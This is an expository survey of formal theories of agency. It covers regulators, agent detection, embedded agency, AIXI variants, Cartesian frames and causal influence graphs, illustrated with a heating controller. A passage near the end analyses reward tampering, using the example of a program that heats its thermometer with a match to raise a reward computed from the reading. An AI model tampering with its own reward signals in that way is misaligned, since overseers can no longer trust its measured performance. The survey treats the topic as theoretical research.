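Suppose a room warms by one degree per turn with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. After each change, a sensor signals "cold" at 18 degrees or below and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm", and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the room starts at 18 degrees with the heater on, it climbs to 21, falls back to 18 and repeats. The set $R$ contains "on" paired with 18, 19 and 20 degrees, and "off" paired with 19, 20 and 21.

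The state "on" thus represents the belief that the room is between 18 and 20 degrees. One turn later, the possibilities are 19, 20 and 21. If the sensor gives no signal, only 19 and 20 remain, which is consistent with the belief that "on" represents. If it signals "warm", the room must be at 21. The thermostat then switches to "off", which represents the belief that the room is between 19 and 21, so its state no longer records the exact temperature.

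By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator with the set $R$ exactly when these beliefs update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The proof is short because $\psi$ and $R$ are the same set written in two ways, so the beliefs add no information about the system beyond the fact that it stays in $R$. If any temperature from 0 to 30 degrees counts as good, the observer can also choose a larger $R$, in which "on" means only that the room is between 0 and 29 degrees.

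The goal may also concern the agent itself, as when an animal regulates its body temperature. The attributed beliefs are still about the environment.

Some models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one, unchanging belief. A detective whose beliefs change with every clue is at the other extreme. Simple robots that seem to do their tasks without a model may therefore have a nearly trivial one. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers should build a regulator by first building a model.

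Apart from small technical choices, the definition treats agent and environment alike. One could equally describe the room as a regulator that keeps the thermostat in a good state. The observer decides which of the two is the agent, what its goal is, and which set $R$ describes how it achieves that goal.

### Whether agents and devices can be told apart

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose distinguishing agents from other systems by their behaviour. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They illustrate the method with the paths of an object in a small grid world.

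A heating controller shows how such a comparison works. Suppose it responds to ten possible temperatures, from 14 to 23 degrees, by switching the heater on or off. A device could follow any of $2^{10} = 1024$ tables of responses, all equally likely. An agent heats the room whenever it is below a target, and there are 11 distinguishable targets, again equally likely. We observe that the controller heats below 19 degrees and not otherwise. If agents and devices were equally probable at first, the probability of an agent is now

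$$\frac{1/11}{1/11 + 1/1024} \approx 0.99$$

The test favours the agent description because it is shorter. Naming one of 11 targets takes about 3.5 bits, while a table takes 10, so the test in effect compares how well the two descriptions compress the behaviour.

The result depends on which descriptions one allows. If half of the devices follow a simple rule, "on below $x$ degrees", with the same 11 possible values of $x$, the probability of an agent falls to 0.66. Further observation would not change this probability, because the simple rule and the target predict the same responses.

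McGregor and colleagues doubt that one can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. They point out that the method of Orseau and colleagues assumes that somebody has already defined the two classes. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues makes the distinction even harder to draw, because it implies that every deterministic device is an agent if every teleo-environment counts as a goal.

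The theorem does not invalidate the compression test, however, because the goal "respond exactly as this table does" takes as many bits to describe as the table and so gives the agent description no advantage. It is still disputed whether the weights on different goals and devices can be more than the observer's choice. If they are only a choice, the test measures how well the behaviour fits one observer's idea of an agent, not a property of the behaviour alone. That can still be useful, since different observers may agree on which goals are simple.

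An experimenter using the adaptation test can distinguish two controllers that behave identically in the ordinary room, for example by replacing the heater with a cooler. Biehl and Virgo note that *Discovering Agents* considers how the system came about, whereas their own definition needs only the finished machine.

But the adaptation test still depends on what the observer counts as a mechanism. If a controller can detect the replacement, the observer can instead treat the signal it detects as an ordinary input to a larger fixed policy. That policy is also deterministic, so it is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment.

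### The four premises of frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from a philosophical definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each condition depends on a choice of reference.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example in which the boundary between a person and their surroundings depends on the activity. A stick the person is holding can count as part of either.

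**Source of action.** A bird flaps its wings by itself, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not fall by itself. Abel and colleagues take a formal version of this condition from *Discovering Agents*, whose results depend on which variables the model includes. This supports the premise only indirectly, because *Discovering Agents* tests whether a policy adapts to its consequences, not where an action originates.

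**Goals.** Any behaviour is consistent with a constant reward, so an observer needs a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. McGregor and colleagues strengthen the case for such a principle by proving that every deterministic system can be assigned a goal, even if the goal must uniquely determine the system's behaviour.

**Adaptation.** A policy that maps each state to an action responds differently to different states, but the mapping itself is fixed. Whether the policy adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh similarly argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

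The conclusion covers any measurement of agency, but the premises are narrower. They concern "nearly all" agents or "many" systems, and the premise about the source of action is only that some cases exist. The argument shows that judging a system's agency requires these choices, but a system might be judged the same way under every reasonable choice.

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than the argument requires. Virgo and colleagues agree that the observer chooses an interpretation, but hold that real patterns in the system's dynamics make that interpretation possible. For example, whether a counter can be interpreted as an exact belief about two biased coins depends on whether it stops at a maximum, which the observer does not choose.

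There may be ways to reduce the observer's role. Virgo and colleagues suggest studying every possible boundary and goal at once, or scoring them numerically. For living things, one could define the good set as the states in which the organism still exists. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing the frame that best predicts or explains the system, but leave comparing such principles to future work.

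### Moving the boundary

Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the results of reinforcement learning, even when a system clearly contains an agent. Abel and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Nan Jiang of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. One can define the agent as the whole network and its random number generator, or as only the last few layers. In the second case, the early layers are part of the environment and their outputs are the agent's observations. Jiang proves that the choice of boundary can change the optimal policy and the *Bellman error*, which is the gap between an estimated value and the value one gets by looking one step ahead.

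Suppose a robot's program must choose between a short path along a cliff and a detour. The short path is worth 10 if the robot stays on it and −20 if it falls, and the detour is worth 8. The motors slip 10% of the time, which is harmless on the detour but sends the robot over the cliff on the short path. The program always chooses the detour.

If the agent is only the program, the slips are part of the environment. The short path is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the detour is optimal. If the agent includes the motors, the slips are its own actions, and a better agent would take the short path without slipping and earn 10.

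| Boundary | Value of short path, best case | Value of detour | Optimal choice | Bellman error of the estimate 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| program only | 7 | 8 | detour | 0 |
| program and motors | 10 | 8 | short path | 2 |

The robot moves the same way and earns 8 on average under both descriptions. The boundary changes only which alternatives we compare it with. An engineer who can rewrite the program but not repair the motors needs the first row, and one who can replace the motors needs the second.

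## Agents that are part of their environment

The interaction loop assumes that only actions and observations cross the boundary between agent and environment, wherever one draws it. This is rarely true of a real controller. For example, if a heating program runs on a chip in the room it heats, conditions in the room can damage the chip, and the chip's waste heat warms the room whatever action the program outputs.

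In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. Three assumptions that hold for Alexei fail for Emmy.

### The assumptions that fail

The interaction loop assumes that nothing in the environment can rewrite the policy. Suppose the heating program has two settings. The high setting earns a reward of 1 per turn, but each turn there is a 10% chance that the heat corrupts the program, which then outputs "off" forever and earns nothing. The low setting earns 0.8 per turn, with a 1% chance of corruption. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no possibility of corruption, the high setting would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and the low setting 8. When corruption is included, the high setting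 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 5.3 and the low setting 0.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 7.3, so the low setting is better.

An ordinary POMDP can still represent this case, but only if the modeller knows how the damage happens. The modeller adds a hidden state, "corrupted", in which the agent's actions do not affect the heater. In the model, the policy stays intact and keeps issuing commands after the damage, but the values are correct.

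The loop also assumes that the agent and its environment are connected only through a fixed channel. But the chip's waste heat affects the room, even though it is not on the list of actions. A second chip next door might run the same program, or an engineer might have read the code and made plans based on it. In both cases, the program's decisions are connected to the rest of the world through something other than its output.

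Finally, an agent like Alexei can model everything outside itself in full detail. A chip with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. A room that contains the chip and a light switch has at least $2^{n+1}$, so the chip cannot have a different state for each state of the room. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such problems are connected. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which also violates the assumption of a fixed channel.

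### Knowing one's own choice

Embedded agents can also reason about themselves, which causes problems even when the environment is simple and fully known. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own source code and looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to one amount and taking $10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

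Given enough time to search, this agent takes the $5. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If $P$ has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is also true, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", it can also prove $P$. The agent therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the $5.

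Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent certain that it will take the $5 gives the other action probability zero, so the expected reward given that action is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. With a little uncertainty the expected reward is defined, but it may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and believes that only a damaged circuit could make it turn right. It then treats turning right as evidence of damage, and so judges it a bad choice however good the road on the right is.

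The agent could occasionally act at random and observe the results. This usually helps, but it can teach the agent the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a job applicant whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An applicant who stole once at random might get away with it and learn that stealing works, but one who stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

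### AIXI and its copies

The best-known theory of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and it gives a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. On turn $k$, with a final turn $m$, it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

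where $U$ is a universal computer. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards in response to the actions. The rest of the formula plans ahead, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each turn. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs that contradict the history. It also calls AIXI "embedded" in an unknown environment, but only in the sense that the two interact.

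Suppose two AIXI agents heat neighbouring rooms that share a wall, so that each is part of the other's environment. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that may rise but never fall. The probability that an AIXI agent turns its heater on cannot be approximated this way. It depends on which action has the higher value, and as a program refines its estimates of the two values, the action with the higher estimate may change at any time. The program would then have to lower a probability it had already raised. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that an environment containing AIXI therefore falls outside the class AIXI considers, so the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth does not apply.

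This doesn't prove that AIXI would do badly alongside a copy of itself. It still predicts almost as well as any program in the class. For example, its total loss exceeds that of a 10-bit program by at most about 10 bits, however long the interaction lasts. But even the best program in the class may predict another AIXI poorly, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the known results about how well AIXI acts all assume that the true environment is in the class.

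### Treating actions as something to predict

An obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions as it does its observations. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gave the first detailed analysis. Its agent, *joint AIXI*, applies a universal mixture of programs to the whole sequence of actions and observations. When the agent acts, the programs that predicted its action therefore gain weight in the mixture.

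One test of joint AIXI uses about the simplest environment possible, where the reward on each turn equals the action, 0 or 1. For a certain sequence of actions, which no program can generate, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives it stays above a fixed positive number.

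The failure involves programs that stop producing output, which can make the mixture's probabilities add up to less than 1. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 on every turn lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions are. Together, the two results imply that the original version keeps giving some probability to the sequence ending, rather than coming to expect the wrong reward.

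Wyeth and Hutter choose the actions adversarially in both proofs. A running joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats it, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. They think rescaling is unlikely to also help in random environments, but this remains an open question.

A *reflective oracle* solves the problem of copies by enlarging the class. It answers questions about whether the output probabilities of programs exceed a threshold, including programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. This prevents a contradiction when a program queries whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is permitted.

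With such an oracle, an agent can belong to the class of things it considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The agent is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although one may never know that they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embedding, but point out that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the theory may not cover how it would try to improve itself.

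### Acting on predictions about oneself

Meulemans and colleagues go on to ask how an agent that predicts its own actions should choose them. It considers possible *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. Let $\rho$ be the weighted mixture of these universes. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent keeps the mixture's predictions of observations and replaces its predictions of actions:

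$$\rho^{\pi}(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\, \rho(o_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k)$$

This looks like the formula for the ordinary interaction loop, except that $\rho(o_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k)$ treats the action as evidence about which universe the agent is in.

Suppose two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The first copy assigns probability 0.4 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.2 to one where each tosses its own coin to decide. If the first copy cooperates, the other cooperates with probability (0.4 + 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.9. If the first copy defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.1. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

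An agent that treats its action as an intervention does not take it as evidence about what the other copy will do. It assigns probability 0.5 to the other copy cooperating whichever action it chooses, so cooperating has an expected value of 1.5 and defecting has an expected value of 3. The two calculations differ in the same way as seeing and doing did for the heater, with the shared program in place of the unrecorded weather.

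Meulemans and colleagues choose the first calculation because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current foundation models also estimate conditional probabilities. The second reason is more about convenience than correctness. The calculation also has the problem of the agent that never turns right. To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require every history to have a positive probability, but this doesn't make the prediction for an untried action accurate. Accordingly, their main theorem shows that if the true universe has some weight in the mixture, the agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds well to its own beliefs. Reaching an equilibrium based on the true similarities between the agents requires further conditions.

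An agent that predicts its own actions may also fail to account for damage when it plans. In the heating example, corruption changes the program's future outputs, but the formula replaces all of them with those of $\pi$. It therefore gives the high setting a value of 10 and the low one a value of 8, as if the policy were protected. Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that plan only a few steps and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. With one step of planning, an intact program that predicts it will stay on the low setting assigns a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 7.3 = 6.9 to switching to high for one turn, compared with 7.3 for staying on low. It chooses correctly because it predicts that it might be corrupted.

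Meulemans and colleagues give the true universe some weight by using either a reflective oracle or a new construction called the *reflective universal inductor*, which can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. They also prove that an agent with a prior favouring short programs expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because a universe that uses the same program twice is shorter to describe. Their approach keeps the interaction loop's alternating actions and observations.

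### When the environment runs the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, drop the fixed channel and the protected policy in two steps. First, they store the agent's code and memory in the environment. On each turn the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines what the next policy actually is. A separate computer with unlimited computing power still runs the agent. In the second step, the environment also runs the agent, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

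Let $\pi_t$ now stand for the contents of the agent's part of the environment at time $t$, and $\rho$ for the laws of the environment, or our best estimate of them. The value of a sequence of such contents is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of turn $t$. The formula contains no choice of action. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which may have at most a fixed number of bits, and the best agent is the one with the highest $V(\pi_1)$.

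One of their examples takes place in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rule. The agent is a square of cells with a pattern called the "heart" at its centre. The utility is 1 for each turn the heart survives. Patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is one that avoids them for as long as possible. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary around it may blur or disappear.

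When the environment can read the agent's code, rewards can depend on that code, whereas in the ordinary agent-environment loop, two programs that respond identically to every history always earn the same reward. For every agent, there is an environment of this code-reading kind that never rewards that agent and always rewards all others, so no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every such environment.

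Demski and Garrabrant object that this measure of intelligence relies on a superintelligent designer who stands outside the world and picks the agent. Emmy has no such position. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring anticipate the worry that an embedded agent must reason about itself. They note that their definition selects the best program whether or not that program reasons about itself. Their reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain how an agent should reason.

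An agent may plan to rely on its own future versions. A working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), shows that in one logical model, a naive approach allows such an agent to put off an important task forever, because each version can reason that a later one will do it.

A smaller change is to add the agent's internal state to a POMDP, which gives a *Cartesian world model*. The boiler and its controller fit this description, with the controller's counter as the internal state. Such a model can represent limited memory and goals about the agent's own state. But the environment can still affect the internal state only through observations. To represent the overheating chip, the rule that updates the internal state would have to take the room's temperature as an input.

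### A finite agent in an infinite computation

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) places the agent inside an environment that can carry out any computation and in which every part follows the same local rule. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid where each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is an automaton in a finite region of the grid, with cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state. Because the region is finite, whatever its size, the agent can store only a limited amount of information.

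They prove that the agent fits the ordinary picture, a policy with memory that interacts with a POMDP, if the outside cells that influence its internal state are exactly its input cells. This condition is demanding. A 10 × 10 region in the Game of Life has 44 cells around it that can affect it within one step, and 96 that can do so within two. An agent with a few sensor cells on one side meets the condition only if nothing that happens on the other sides can affect it. The condition fails for Orseau and Ring's gliders.

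Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such agents, *interactivity*. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that does so when given $y$. Then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

An agent that always does the same thing scores low on interactivity because its future is simple, and one that tosses coins scores low because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that capacity limits how high an agent can score, and suggest that interactivity measures an ability to keep adapting. The exact definition seems too generous for this, because a machine that replays a loop of 1,000 random bits scores high without learning anything. Its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but very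 few given its past.

The version that can be computed avoids this example. It rewards the agent for behaviour on which a predictor that keeps learning makes smaller errors than its frozen copy. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition, so the result that agents must never stop learning comes from the goal and not from the agent being embedded in its environment.

In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had a linear predictor. When the policy was a deep network with nonlinear ReLU units, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. A deep network without nonlinear units sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor can follow only by continuing to learn. Adding layers raised interactivity a lot, and widening them raised it a little. Because the experiments have no external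 environment, they are evidence about which networks can keep learning but do not test what happens when the world can alter the agent.

The table shows which assumptions of the interaction loop each approach keeps.

| Approach | Protected policy | Fixed channel | Agent can model everything outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | yes | yes | yes, if it is computable |
| Cartesian world model | yes | yes | no |
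| Meulemans and colleagues | yes, when planning in full | yes | yes, with unlimited computation |
| Orseau and Ring | no | no | no, but the designer needs a model |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | only if the inputs are the sole way in | only if the inputs are the sole way in | no |

### Constructing the boundary

The last two approaches still need somebody to mark which cells belong to the agent. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, do not assume one correct boundary and instead study how different boundaries are related. A *Cartesian frame* over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world $a \cdot e$ for each pair. One can write it as a table. Here is a frame for the heater, with the room's temperature as the world:

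| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 15 | 23 |
| Heater off | 10 | 18 |

The agent can *ensure* an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and *prevent* the event if some row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* an event if it can do both. The agent can ensure that the room is above 10 degrees by turning the heater on, but it cannot prevent this, since a mild night gives 18 degrees even with the heater off. The only events the agent controls are "15 or 23 degrees", which occurs exactly when the heater is on, and its opposite.

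If the agent can see the weather before it chooses, the frame gains the rows "on if cold", with outcomes 15 and 18, and "on if mild", with outcomes 10 and 23. The agent now also controls whether the temperature ends up between 15 and 18 degrees. A frame represents observing the weather as having options that depend on it, and has no separate component for observations.

A *morphism* from a frame $(A, E, \cdot)$ to a frame $(B, F, \star)$ consists of a map $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and a map $h$ from $F$ to $E$ such that, for all $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$,

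$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

A morphism maps agents forward and environments back, as transformations between reinforcement learning frameworks do. Its condition is stricter, because mapping the agent forward must lead to the same world as mapping the environment back, while a framework transformation only has to keep the order of the agents' scores. The two-row heater frame has a morphism to the four-row one, which sends each option to itself. No morphism goes in the other direction, because the plain "on" and "off" rows force $h$ to match cold with cold and mild with mild, and no row of the two-row frame gives 15 on a cold night and 18 on a mild one.

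Moving the boundary changes what the agent controls. Suppose a program switches a heater through a relay that may be stuck open, and the possible worlds differ only in whether the heater is on. If the agent includes both the program and the relay, and can choose the relay's state, it controls the heater. If the relay is part of the environment, the program can ensure that the heater is off but not that it is on, so it doesn't control the heater. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving part of the agent into the environment *externalising*. The smaller agent is a *subagent* of the larger one, as a player is of a team.

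Another way to get a subagent is *committing*, which deletes some of the agent's rows. For example, if an agent rewrites its own policy to rule out certain actions, its later self is a subagent of its earlier self. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent comes from a commitment followed by externalising, though either step may be trivial.

Frames also make the effect of a coarser description easy to see. If the worlds record only whether the heater is on, the cold and mild columns of the first table become identical, and merging them does not change what the agent can bring about.

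The framework assumes free choice and contains no probabilities or goals; Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them as future work. It can compare the program with and without its relay, but it cannot identify the program in a description of the room's physics, because nothing in that description chooses between rows. Within any one frame, the agent is as separate from its environment as it is in the interaction loop.

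### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph can show how the environment reaches the agent. For the heating chip, let $\Pi_t$ be the program on the chip at turn $t$, $A_t$ its output and $T_t$ the room's temperature. The graph has the arrows

$$\Pi_t \to A_t \to T_t \to \Pi_{t+1}$$

and another from $\Pi_t$ to $\Pi_{t+1}$. The arrow from temperature to program represents the damage. An engineer who moves the chip to a cool cellar removes this arrow, and the high setting is then worth 10 instead of 5.3. The graph thus supports interventions on the agent itself, which the interaction loop can't express without redefining the environment.

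Standard influence diagrams, such as those in *Agent Incentives* (2021), have no variable like $\Pi_t$, so nothing in the diagram can alter the policy. Mechanism variables can represent such changes, and so can the model in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), where one part of each action affects the environment and the other sets the agent's next policy. This adds an arrow from $A_t$ to $\Pi_{t+1}$. If only one policy is available, the model reduces to the standard agent. The paper states that the model overestimates real agents, which cannot rewrite themselves in any way at any time.

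Graphs can also show when an agent has a reason to tamper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the rule that if every path from a variable to the utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent can gain from influencing that variable only by making it more informative. A program that uses a thermometer reading only to choose its actions therefore has no reason to falsify the reading. If the program's reward is computed from the reading, another path leads directly from the reading to the utility, and the program may gain by heating the thermometer with a match.

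However, an agent does not necessarily act on the true causal graph. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) points out that the causal structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the one that generates its data. For example, a learner that ignores the arrow from temperature to program will choose the high setting.

A causal model also gives the right answer in the choice between $5 and $10. Setting the agent's output to "take the $10" replaces the function that computes it, and the rest of the model then returns $10, whatever the agent can prove about itself. But Demski and Garrabrant say that most of the work in such solutions is dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent. In the example of two copies of a program, the better action depends on how this is done. Defecting is better if the graph has separate variables for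 the copies' outputs, because setting one doesn't change the other. If the graph instead has a variable for the code they share, setting it changes both outputs, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

The graph does not determine which of these variables the agent can set or, in the cellular automaton, which cells make up $\Pi_t$. An outside observer has to choose them as part of the reference frame, and choose again when the pattern moves across the grid.
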